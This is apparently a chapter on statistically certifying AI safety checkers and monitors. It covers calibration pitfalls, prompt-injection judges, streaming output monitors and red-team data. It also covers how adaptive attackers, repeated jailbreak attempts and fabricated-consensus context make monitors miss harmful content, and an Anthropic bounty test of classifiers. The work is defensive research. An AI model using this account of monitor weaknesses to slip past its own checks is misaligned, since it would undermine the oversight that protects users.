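Using the calibration data to choose a model breaks exchangeability, because the calibration cases influenced the choice and the new case did not. Suppose twenty equally good checkers have independent errors, and the developer sets each threshold from the same 59 unsafe examples to give an average miss rate of 5%. The developer then keeps the checker with the fewest false alarms on a large set of safe cases. Since the checkers are equally good, this is the one whose threshold was highest by chance, so it also misses the most unsafe cases. Its true miss rate will be above 11% about half the time.

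The rank argument works for any target α chosen in advance, because such a target doesn't depend on the data. A developer who relaxes α after seeing that a slightly higher threshold would remove many false alarms breaks this assumption, because the new α depends on where the calibration scores happened to fall.

Deleting awkward examples also breaks exchangeability, because nobody will delete similar cases after deployment. With 59 unsafe examples, a 5% limit on the miss rate and 95% confidence, the threshold is the lowest score. If the developer removes the two lowest-scoring examples as "mislabelled", the threshold becomes the third-lowest of the original 59 scores. If those two examples were actually unsafe, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% rises from 4.8% to 43%.

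Recalibrating until a check passes breaks the assumption that δ covers one attempt. A script that splits the data again with a new random seed after every failure breaks the same assumption, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Calibration cases can also leak into a reference set, such as a blocklist or the examples in a prompt. A leaked case matches itself exactly, so the checker appears to catch it. Suppose 40 of 59 unsafe calibration cases have leaked and the threshold is the third-lowest score. The leaked cases all score high, so the threshold is the third-lowest score among the other 19, and a new unsafe case gets through with probability 3/20, or 15%, instead of 3/60, or 5%. The quadcopter study could reuse its stored failures because it measured each one's distance to the nearest *other* failure.

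### Limiting what the developer learns

One remedy is to tell the developer only whether a version passed. Suppose the developer may submit up to N versions and stops at the first pass. Each new version then depends only on the training data, any randomness in the rewriting, and the fact that all earlier versions failed. The developer could have written the whole sequence before anyone opened the held-out set, so the Bonferroni correction works as it does for a fixed list of N versions.

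This stops working as the answers become more detailed. If the developer learns how many of 903 attacks each version missed, there are 904 possible answers, and each could lead to a different rewrite. After three tests, there are more than 700 million possible paths.

CRISP, the second method of Jawad and colleagues, gives the rewriter some feedback but limits the number of paths. Each round produces up to two new prompts. One is a rewrite of the certified prompt that passes the most harmless training texts, and is meant to reduce false alarms. The other is a rewrite of the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and is meant to catch more of them. A language model does the rewriting, using a few examples of mistakes and correct decisions, all from the training data.

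Each new prompt then goes through a version of Guess-and-Check, which Ryan Rogers and colleagues published in 2020 as a way to reuse a held-out set:

1. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks, allowing an error probability of β. If the bound is above α, reject the prompt without opening the held-out set.
2. Otherwise, calculate the same kind of bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, certify the prompt and report the training bound. The rewriter learns only that the check succeeded.
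3. If the training bound is not higher, record a failure. Round the held-out miss rate down to a coarse grid, add a margin for rounding and sampling error, and report the total. Certify the prompt only if the total is at most α.
4. If no grid spacing leaves a large enough margin, report nothing and end the search.

The error probability β shrinks as the held-out set gets more use:

β = δ · cᵢ · c_f / ν, where cⱼ = 6 / (π²(j + 1)²)

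Here i is the number of earlier checks on the held-out set, and f is the number that failed. The divisor ν is the number of possible histories with those counts, where histories differ in which checks failed and which rounded values the procedure reported.

The proof uses the tree of all prompts that the search could produce. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, the history of answers determines the next prompt. The held-out attacks only determine which path the search takes through the tree, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for each prompt in it. For given i and f, dividing by ν keeps the total error allowance for all histories at or below δ·cᵢ·c_f. The weights cⱼ sum to 1, so the allowance for the whole tree is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified prompt meets the limit.

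A successful check lowers β much less than a failed one does. With δ at 10%, β is 3.7% for the first check and 0.03% after ten successes. If one of those ten checks had failed and the procedure had reported that check's miss rate in steps of five percentage points, β would be below one in two million.

### CRISP against the fixed pool

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, including the four where the fixed pool, CPS, had no certified prompt. The table gives results on separate test data.

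| Judge and limit | BIPIA: CRISP misses | BIPIA: false alarms, CRISP / CPS | Deepset: CRISP misses | Deepset: false alarms, CRISP / CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 2% | 42% / 16% | 2% | 17% / none certified |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 11% | 14% / 14% | 13% | 5% / 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 20% | 14% / 12% | 11% | 4% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | 1% | 22% / none certified | 4% | 6% / none certified |
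| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | 14% | 15% / none certified | 5% | 1% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 18% | 11% / 14% | 9% | 0% / 0% |

In the eight settings where both methods certified a prompt, CRISP had fewer false alarms in only one, and CPS had fewer in three. CRISP's advantage is therefore that it can find a certifiable prompt when the pool contains none. At the 10% limit on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini, where both methods found one, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents and CPS's blocked 16%.

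The requirement on the training attacks helps explain this caution. With a 10% limit, a prompt may miss about 7% of BIPIA's 301 training attacks at the first check, but only about 4% after ten successful checks. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so after four checks the upper bound on the miss rate is above 10% even for a prompt that catches all of them. The search can therefore never use the held-out set a fifth time.

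Jawad and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. At a 20% limit, CRISP found a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts had miss rates within the limit on test data. At a 30% limit, it found a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the limit. With δ at 10%, the guarantee would have allowed about five violations in each experiment. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits.

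Long searches added little. In one run on BIPIA at the 20% limit, the prompt earned a certificate after a single rewrite but blocked half of the harmless texts. After ten rounds, false alarms had fallen to 17%, and another thirty didn't change the chosen prompt.

CRISP has to run separately for each limit, and each run has its own error allowance. A developer who tries three limits on the same attacks and picks the result they like best should add up the three allowances, for a total of 30%. CRISP uses the harmless held-out texts only at the end, to choose among the certified prompts. If these texts had also guided the rewriting, they would no longer give a fair estimate of the chosen prompt's false alarms.

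### Choosing among models

A developer with several trained models can avoid selection bias by choosing the model on one part of the data and calibrating it on the rest. This leaves fewer cases for calibration, and any split of 59 unsafe cases leaves too few to certify a 5% limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. Calibrating all twenty models on the same cases with a Bonferroni correction is also valid, but requires at least 117 unsafe cases.

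Another option is to lower the target enough to cover the worst possible selection bias. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2026) examines a bound of this kind by Yang and Kuchibhotla. With twenty models, 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the bound guarantees only that the average error rate is at most 15.3%. Restoring the 10% guarantee means lowering the target to about 4.7%. With 200 cases, the adjusted target falls below zero, so no useful threshold remains.

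Liang and colleagues instead restore the symmetry between the calibration cases and the new one. Their method puts ranges around numerical predictions and favours the model with the narrowest ranges. For every possible value of the new outcome, it adds the new case to the calibration data with that value, repeats the model selection, and keeps the value if the selected model's range contains it. Because all n + 1 cases play the same part in the selection, the usual average guarantee holds without splitting the data.

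The same idea would work for a checker. The developer provisionally treats the new case as unsafe and adds it to the n unsafe examples. For each model, the developer sets a threshold that leaves at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 scores below it. The developer then selects the model with the fewest false alarms on a fixed set of safe cases and flags the new case if that model's score for it reaches the model's threshold.

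One extra case can move each threshold by only one rank, so only near-best models can replace the original choice. For ordinary prediction errors, the result is a union of ranges around the near-best models' predictions. This union is wider than the naive range when those predictions differ, but the extra width vanishes in large samples if the best models make similar predictions. The method requires running all the near-best models on every new case, and it gives no high-confidence guarantee for one calibration set.

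Choosing a different model for each input is even riskier. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) gives a worst case that also applies to checkers. Suppose each of twenty checkers misses 5% of unsafe cases, and every unsafe case gets past exactly one of them. A system that follows whichever checker is most lenient on each input then misses every unsafe case, even though each checker meets its own limit.

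Their remedy is to select a checker at random and limit how much the results can change each checker's probability of being selected. Each checker starts with a fixed probability, such as 1/20, and the selection rule may multiply it by at most e^η. If each checker's miss rate is at most α, the selected checker's is at most αe^η. The rule may also add a small amount of probability, τ, which raises the bound to αe^η + τ.

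If the rule may double the probabilities, it picks the lenient checker in the example 10% of the time, and the miss rate equals the 10% bound. To keep misses at 5%, the developer has to calibrate each checker to 2.5%. A factor of twenty lets the rule choose freely, but each checker then needs a target of 0.25%, as with a Bonferroni correction. Because the selection is random, two identical cases can also get different decisions.

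### Choosing the limit afterwards

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, make it valid to change α after seeing the results. They use a *confidence band*, a set of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For a checker, the simplest version says that at every threshold

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The developer can look at the false alarms at every threshold, choose any threshold, and state its upper bound as the limit. It doesn't matter how the developer chose, because the bounds at all thresholds hold simultaneously.

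With 903 unsafe examples and δ at 10%, the margin is 4.1 percentage points. A developer who chooses a 10% limit after looking at the data can therefore allow 53 misses, compared with 78 if the limit had been fixed beforehand. For that one limit, the chance of a violation is then below 0.03%, far less than the 10% the developer was willing to accept.

Much of this loss occurs because the margin is the same at every threshold, even though low miss rates vary less between samples than rates near 50%. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla recommend a more complicated band that is narrower at the extremes. A developer who can name a few possible limits in advance can take the simpler approach of dividing δ among them. With five limits, this allows 71 misses at the 10% limit.

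### Repeated refitting

*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions made in stages, where each threshold applies only to cases that met the earlier ones. The paper applies this to a supply chain in which each level's stock is chosen for the demand scenarios that the earlier levels can meet.

Reusing calibration data can break the guarantee even if the scores never change. In one of their examples, two stages are each designed to keep half of the cases that reach them, so at least a quarter should survive both. The first stage keeps the lower-scoring half, and the second keeps the higher-scoring half of the survivors. If both thresholds come from the same 40 cases, a new case survives both stages with probability 10/41, or 24.4%. The probability falls short because the calibration case that sets the first threshold always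 survives the first stage. Dropping that case before setting the second threshold restores the guarantee.

Refitting the score to earlier calibration results can do much more damage, because the new score may treat those cases as easy. Yang and colleagues prove that each reused case can take away one rank. For a checker whose threshold is the k-th lowest score among n unsafe cases, the miss probability can rise from k/(n + 1) to k/(f + 1), where f is the number of fresh cases. The leaked blocklist followed this formula, with k = 3 and f = 19. To be safe against the worst case, the developer has to calculate k from the fresh cases alone and, if there are none, flag everything.

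Each stage therefore uses a separate, previously unused part of the calibration data. In a three-stage simulation with 1,000 calibration cases, 81.98% of new cases met all the requirements, against a target of 81.82%. The average inventory cost was 5.5% lower than with a Bonferroni method that used all 1,000 calibration cases at every stage.

However, data requirements add up across stages. With ten stages and only 300 calibration cases, at least one stage had too few cases for a usable threshold in 33 of 50 runs, while the Bonferroni method always had enough. A compromise is to use one fresh part for several stages and open another only after a refit. Refitting on training data alone avoids the problem, and it gave lower costs than fresh parts in all six settings where the two were compared. A team should therefore use fresh calibration data for a rewrite only when the rewrite has to respond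 to calibration results.

### How many issued certificates are wrong

Even a valid procedure can issue certificates that are mostly wrong. Its guarantee limits the probability that it certifies a checker *and* the certificate is false. Someone who already has a certificate wants to know a different probability:

P(wrong, given certified) = P(certified and wrong) / P(certified)

The numerator is at most δ, but if certificates are rare, the ratio can be anything up to 100%.

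Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured both probabilities for a method that selects recordings of simulated robots as training data. A learned score ranks the recordings, and Learn-then-Test looks for a threshold that keeps unsafe recordings to at most 25% of those selected. The method uses 200 labelled recordings and sets δ to 10%. The researchers knew every recording's true label, so they could repeat the calibration 2,000 times for each of three versions of the score and count the false certificates.

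| Task | Certified | Certified and wrong | Wrong, given certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The rate of "certified and wrong" outcomes stayed below 10% in every task, so the guarantee held. But all 283 certificates for PointGoal2 were false. In that task, the score didn't separate safe from unsafe recordings well enough to meet the limit, so only an unusually favourable sample could produce a certificate.

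Dividing δ by the certification rate gives an upper bound on the share of certificates that are wrong. This bound is 15% for PointGoal1 and above 100%, which is useless, for PointGoal2. A user with one calibration sample has to estimate the certification rate from that sample. Haroon and Fleming tested a cautious version of such an estimate on twenty tasks. The resulting bound held in all 24 combinations of task and score with certification rates of at least 10%, but in only 25 of the 40 combinations that earned any certificates. The failures all had certification rates of 7% or less, which the method overestimated by a factor of three to thirteen. The bound is therefore least reliable when certificates are most likely to be wrong.

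The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests many checkers. Suppose it tests 1,000, of which 900 break the limit, with δ at 5%. Up to 45 bad checkers pass. If 80 of the 100 good ones also pass, 36% of the certificates are wrong. If the pass rates stayed the same, requiring a second test on new cases would leave about two bad checkers and 64 good ones, so about 3% of the certificates would be wrong.

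### A procedure for handling the data

A team that expects to rewrite its checker several times could proceed as follows.

1. Before scoring anything, write down the kind of cases the claim covers, α, δ, the maximum number of versions and the rule for choosing among versions that pass. If the limit might change, list the alternatives and divide δ among them too.
2. Fix the labels and the reasons for excluding a case without looking at the checker's scores. Apply the same exclusions to every case, and state them in the claim.
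3. Divide the data into a development set, a certification set and a confirmation set. Keep near-duplicates and cases from the same source together. Search the prompts, blocklists and other reference material for certification cases, and remove any matches.
4. Use the development set for every choice that needs detailed feedback, including the model, the score, the wording of the prompt and the threshold.
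5. Give the certification set to someone outside the development team, or to a program that returns only "pass" or "fail" and logs every request. Test each version at δ divided by the maximum number of versions, and stop at the first pass. With 200 unsafe cases, a 10% limit, δ at 5% and five versions, each version may miss up to ten cases. A checker that truly misses 3% would pass about 96% of the time. Five separate sets of 40 cases would be too small for any version to pass, because a version with no misses needs at least 44.
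6. If developers need more than pass or fail, use Guess-and-Check from the start. Once anyone has seen which certification cases a version missed, move the whole set into development and collect a new one. Testing on the new set still counts as another attempt, so reserve part of δ for it in advance.
7. Test the certified version once on the confirmation set, and withdraw the certificate if it fails. Publish the number of versions tested and the number that failed along with the certificate.
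8. Treat any later change to the model, prompt, threshold or reference material as a new version that needs its own certificate.

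## A monitor calibrated on red-team conversations and synthetic harmful examples

Careful handling of calibration data can't help if the data differ from the cases the checker will be used on. Developers often have few records of real attacks on a language model, so they calibrate on substitutes, such as attacks by recruited testers (a *red team*) or harmful text written by another model. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of data to test an alarm that reads a model's output as the model produces it.

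### One score for a whole conversation

A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output is safe and updates its estimate after every step. A step can be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The alarm goes off the first time the estimate falls below a fixed level. If we reverse the scores so that high means suspicious, this happens when the highest score at any step reaches the threshold. The maximum therefore serves as the conversation's single score, and the earlier methods apply without change. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control to get a guarantee that holds on average, and the upper-bound rule from Bates and colleagues to get one that holds with high confidence.

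Each whole conversation counts as one case, as each quadcopter flight did, so the method needs no correction for checking many steps. But the maximum score tends to rise with the number of steps, so the alarm will interrupt more safe conversations if they are longer than the conversations in the calibration set. The guarantee on misses also doesn't depend on when the alarm goes off, so an alarm at the last step counts as a catch even if the user has already read everything harmful.

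### What the monitor caught

The red-team data are conversations from 2022 in which testers tried to get a language model to misbehave, each with a rating of whether the attack succeeded. FineHarm contains single exchanges from two earlier collections, in which language models wrote much of the text. On both data sets, Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms and then measured how many unsafe outputs the monitor caught.

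False alarms stayed within the limits on both datasets. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in FineHarm, but on the red-team conversations the share it caught levelled off below 80%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the verifiers. The FineHarm verifier was a small model that its developers had fine-tuned on FineHarm's training set, whereas the verifier for the red-team conversations was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, used without further fine-tuning.

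That explanation is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in length, style and labelling. An experiment on maths problems gives cleaner evidence, because only the score changed. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a verifier built to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the probabilities the solving model gave its own words caught about 50%. The fitted verifier's result on FineHarm is weak evidence of how well it would catch attacks from other sources, because its training and test examples came from the same collection.

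The researchers compared their single-threshold monitor with e-valuator, an earlier method that trains a separate estimator for every step and tests the accumulating evidence. One version of e-valuator caught more of the successful red-team attacks, while the single-threshold monitor caught more on FineHarm and raised alarms earlier on both.

The test of a limit on the miss rate used only the maths problems, where "unsafe" means that the final answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The miss rate stayed within the limit for both models, but strict limits caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral.

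Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct answers. That share doesn't directly affect either rate, because the miss rate covers only wrong answers and the false-alarm rate covers only correct ones. A more likely reason is that a strong model's rare mistakes look more like correct solutions. Claude also provides fewer wrong answers for calibration, which makes the threshold more cautious. A developer who replaces the model behind a monitor needs to recalibrate the threshold, even if the users and the verifier stay the same.

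### Whose attacks the certificate describes

A miss limit calibrated on the red-team data would apply to successful attacks by those testers, with their methods, against that model. Attackers today may use other methods, and a newer model may fail in other ways.

The false-alarm limit also applies to an unusual population, because the safe conversations in this data set are failed attacks. A 5% limit means that at most 5% of failed attacks set off the alarm. Ordinary users seldom write anything like a failed attack, so their false-alarm rate is probably lower, but a developer would need ordinary conversations to measure it.

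Even if the kinds of attack stay the same, a change in their proportions can break a limit. Suppose 80% of a red team's attacks are of type A, of which the checker misses 2%, and 20% are of type B, of which it misses 20%. The overall miss rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

If the proportions are reversed in use, it becomes

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

The checker and its threshold are the same in both cases, but a certificate for a 6% limit would be correct for the red team's mix and badly wrong for the other mix. The proportions in a red-team set often reflect what the testers found interesting or what their employer paid for. Real attackers will prefer type B once they learn that it works, which pushes the miss rate towards 20%.

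If the developer knows the new proportions, they can correct for the change by weighting the calibration examples. Each type-A attack would count a quarter as much as before and each type-B attack four times as much. The developer then lowers the threshold until the weighted miss rate meets the limit. Weighting makes the estimated miss rate less precise, since 1,000 attacks with these weights carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. The correction also fails if the attackers change the mix again. A separate limit for each type, like those for the surgical videos, would hold for any mix of A and B, but not for a type C that the red team never tried.

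### Duplicates, authors and labels

Attack collections often contain many versions of the same attack. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates before randomly splitting their guardrail data, but paraphrases remained. If one version of an attack is in the calibration set and another is in the test set, the test mostly measures how well the checker handles attacks it was calibrated on.

Prompts from one author raise a similar problem. Suppose 20 testers write 30 attacks each and the checker catches all 600. If the attacks were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%. But suppose each tester has a single technique, which the checker either always catches or always misses. The sample then contains only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 14%. The 14% bound applies if future attacks will come from new people, so a developer should report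 the number of authors along with the number of prompts.

If another model labels the calibration data, the guarantee covers only the harmful outputs that model labels unsafe. Suppose it labels 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs unsafe. Calibration holds the checker's misses among these 900 to 5%, or 45. If the checker tends to miss the same kinds of output as the labelling model and misses 60 of the other 100, its true miss rate is 10.5%. If it misses all 100, the rate is 14.5%.

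Checking the labels by hand can be hard when harm is rare. If those 100 outputs are scattered among 100,000 that the model labelled safe, a person who reads 1,000 of them will find about one. In the maths experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini labelled each answer with the correct solution available for comparison. Harmful content has no equivalent reference, so labelling errors are likely to be more common.

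### Attackers who react to the threshold

The calibration attacks were written before the threshold was set, so they could not be adapted to it. A real attacker can submit a prompt, see that the checker blocks it, and rewrite it. Later prompts then depend on the threshold, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold's value, since each refusal shows which side of it the prompt was on.

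Repeated attempts are a problem even without clever rewriting. The certificate limits the chance that a single attack gets through, but an attacker may need only one success in many attempts. The risk grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on how similar they are to one another.

Jawad and colleagues tested this with Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker submits up to N variations of an attack and succeeds if any gets through. They used the BIPIA data, where attacks are hidden in documents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser that imposes no limit on misses, missed 37% of attacks on the first attempt and 80% within 40 attempts. The prompt that CRISP certified for a 10% miss limit missed 2% on the first attempt and no more than 7% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, a 2% miss rate would have grown to 87% within 100 attempts,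 so the prompt must have kept blocking most of the attacks it blocked at first.

This is encouraging, but the same prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents. The authors call the experiment a robustness check and say their certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts or attackers who adapt. They add that a change in the attack mix, the users or the judge model can invalidate it.

A developer could calibrate on whole campaigns instead of single prompts, where a campaign is everything one tester tries against the working monitor. A miss would mean that any harmful attempt in the campaign got through. The guarantee would cover attackers who are exchangeable with the testers, including in skill and persistence. But the attempts depend on the threshold the testers faced, so the developer would have to fix the threshold first and certify it by counting the campaigns that succeeded. If none of 59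 independent campaigns succeeds, the campaign success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

### When other text changes the score

An attacker can also change the text around a question without changing the question itself. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions after reading other models' answers. They calibrated on answers the models gave alone, so that the set of answers a model kept as plausible contained the correct one 90% of the time. Across four open models and two sets of questions, this coverage fell to 73.9% when the models first read a fabricated conversation in which every participant gave the same wrong answer. Coverage rose slightly when the participants disagreed or all gave the correct answer.

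An attacker can concentrate the damage where a user is least likely to notice it. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who didn't know the correct answers and targeted the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Weighting the calibration examples can't fix this. The questions haven't changed, so each gets a weight of one. If the fabricated conversation counts as part of the input, the correct weights depend on what the attacker will write, and the attacker can change that at any time. Setting a separate threshold for each model helped some of them, but three of the four still fell to between 61% and 74%.

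Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage by making the models keep more answers, an average of 3.1 out of 4 instead of 2.4. A system that acts on its own only when one plausible answer remains, and otherwise asks a person, acted alone on 44.6% of questions without pressure and with the original calibration. Under pressure and with the new calibration, it acted alone on 3.6%.

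These experiments measured correct answers to exam-style questions, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a guardrail, though the mechanism could. A guardrail that reads a long conversation, a retrieved document or messages from other agents may score the same harmful request lower in some contexts than in others. Its calibration set should therefore include the surrounding text as well as the request.

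### How generated examples can help

When real unsafe cases are scarce, a developer can generate thousands with a language or image model. Pooling them with the real cases is the simplest way to use them, but it can break the guarantee. Suppose there are 15 real and 1,000 generated unsafe cases, and the generated ones are all easier to detect. With a 5% target, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score in the pool, which is above all 15 real scores. A new real case falls below the highest of those 15 scores with probability at least 15/16, so the checker misses at least 15/16 of real cases on average, or about 94%.

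*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer method, SPI, which uses the generated cases to set the threshold and the real cases to limit how far it can move. SPI was designed for models that return sets of possible labels, but it also applies to a checker if catching an unsafe case is treated as the equivalent of including the correct label in the set.

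With 15 real cases, a new unsafe case can have any of 16 ranks. For each rank, SPI calculates a window, which is where a real score of that rank would probably fall among the generated scores if both kinds had the same distribution. "Probably" means with at least 60% probability in the paper's experiments. The new score is then moved to the nearest generated score inside the window for its rank, and the checker compares the result with the threshold from the generated cases. For a 10% target, that threshold has about 10% of the generated scores below it, which leads to these decisions:

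| Rank of the new score | Share of generated scores below it, from one end of the window to the other | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1% to 9.6% | Pass |
| Second-lowest | 5% to 18% | Depends on the generated scores |
| Third-lowest | 9.7% to 25% | Depends on the generated scores |
| Fourth-lowest or higher | Starts at 15% or more | Flag |

The new case can pass only if it has one of the three lowest ranks, so the miss probability is at most 3/16, or 18.75%. In effect, SPI uses the threshold from the generated cases, but raises it to the lowest real score if it is below that score and lowers it to the third-lowest if it is above that one.

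This worst-case guarantee holds however unrealistic the generated cases are, even if the developer selects a fixed number of them after looking at the real ones. It requires the real cases to be exchangeable with the new case and the generated scores to have no ties. A second theorem gives a limit that depends on the total variation distance between real and generated scores, the same distance as in the DNA-screening penalty. With the paper's settings, that limit is weaker than the worst-case one even if the distance is zero.

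Bashari and colleagues tested SPI on an image classifier that chose among 30 labels, using 15 real and 1,000 generated images for each label. The table shows how often the returned set left out the correct label. The target was 10%.

| Correct label | Generated images only | Real images only | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 9.6% | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Siberian husky | 55.6% | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Admiral (a butterfly) | 99.8% | 6.4% | 18.7% |

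The generated lighters were realistic enough for SPI to get close to the target, and it returned 3.9 labels on average, compared with 5.4 when calibrated on real images alone. The generated huskies and butterflies were misleading, but the worst-case limit kept the miss rate to about 19%. The husky miss rate was slightly above the 18.75% limit, within sampling error.

With a 5% target, the advantage is less clear. The ordinary method can't support that target with 15 real cases, so it returns all 30 labels, while SPI returns three to seven. But SPI's guarantee there is only 6.25%. A developer could get the same guarantee without generated data by using the lowest real score as the threshold. The ordinary method uses this threshold in the paper's results for the 10% target, and it returns slightly smaller sets than SPI does at 5%.

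Generated data therefore don't remove the need for real examples. With n real unsafe cases, SPI's worst-case limit on the miss rate is either zero, which means flagging everything, or at least 1/(n + 1), the same minimum as without generated data.

SPI also has a class-conditional form, which runs the procedure separately within each class and gives the same worst-case limit for each. A developer who wants to limit misses would use only real and generated unsafe cases. The same approach could cover individual attack types, with each type's limit depending on its number of real examples.

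*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to other kinds of guarantee. The method runs an existing procedure three times: on the real data with target α, on the real data with a looser target α + ε, and on the pooled data with target α. For a checker, this gives three thresholds, and the method uses the middle one. The error rate is then at most α + ε, even if the generated data are worthless. With α at 5% and ε at 2%, for example, the developer accepts a possible miss rate of 7% in return for fewer false alarms if the generated data are good. The method also works with conformal risk control, so it can limit partial misses.

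Both methods protect against unrealistic generated cases, but they still need the real cases to be representative. If all 15 real attacks came from one red team, the guarantee covers only that team's attacks.

### How Anthropic set and tested its classifiers

Some of the best-known safety classifiers rely heavily on generated data, though for training rather than calibration. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. The developers wrote a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models then generated examples of each kind, and the developers expanded the set with translations, paraphrases and known attack techniques. The output classifier scores the reply after each token and stops it if the score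 exceeds a threshold, the same alarm rule Schirmer and colleagues use.

In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The 95% is a measured rate, not a finite-sample guarantee, but a bound would be easy to add. If a checker missed 50 of 1,000 independent attacks, its miss rate would be below 6.3% with 95% confidence. This bound would apply only to attacks from the same source as the test set.

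A successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares several classifiers by setting each one's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with an AI assistant, and then measuring how often attacks succeed. This fixes the false-alarm rate but sets no limit on the miss rate, which depends on the classifier and the attacks. It is a fair way to compare classifiers, and it makes sense for a company with plenty of ordinary conversations and few real attacks.

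Anthropic also tested an early version against people who could adapt their attacks. It invited 405 participants to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a technique that got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Some participants still extracted harmful information, and this version refused far more harmless requests than later ones.

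Such a test covers how attackers react to refusals, which a fixed calibration set leaves out, but its results are harder to turn into a miss rate. Even if all 405 people had taken part and were a random sample of future attackers, up to 0.7% of attackers could succeed, at 95% confidence, and one of them could publish the technique for everyone else to use.

The test also uncovered a software error that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged harmful text. Because of this error, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, even though the classifier had flagged the text correctly. Calibrating the classifier would not have revealed the error.

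## Agents that take many checked actions: from one check to a whole task

An agent working through a long task gives its checker many chances to fail, as does an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt. Most of the guarantees so far apply to a single unsafe case, but a user wants to know whether a whole task, or a month of tasks, will end without harm. That depends on how many unsafe actions the agent proposes and whether the checker's misses tend to occur together.

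### Adding up misses

Suppose an agent proposes m unsafe actions and the checker misses each with probability at most α. The expected number of misses is then at most mα, because expected values add even when the misses are dependent. The probability of at least one miss is also at most mα. This *union bound*, which justifies the Bonferroni correction, holds under any dependence, but it is useless once mα reaches 1.

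If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is at most

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With α at 5%, the three calculations give:

| Unsafe actions, m | Expected misses | Chance of any miss, union bound | Chance of any miss, independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 64.2% |

The independence formula can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance that the task succeeds, but the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Similarly, ten checks that each miss 5% of the time could let something through in 5% of tasks if they always fail together,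 or in 50% if no two ever fail together.

Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that the formula is still a valid upper limit under a weaker condition than independence. The checker must miss each action with probability at most α *given that it caught all the earlier ones*. An ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't ensure this condition, because it covers each action on its own.

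### One threshold for every action

Even if the actions are independent, a shared threshold makes the misses dependent. If the calibration sample happens to set the threshold too high, it is too high for every action.

The effect is easy to calculate when the threshold is the lowest of n unsafe calibration scores. Put those scores together with the scores of m future unsafe actions, and assume that all n + m are exchangeable and no two are equal. The checker catches every future action exactly when the lowest score of all belongs to a calibration example. Each of the n + m cases is equally likely to have the lowest score, so

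P(no misses among m unsafe actions) = n / (n + m)

RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, lists the same formula for the chance that m future measurements all lie above the lowest of n earlier ones.

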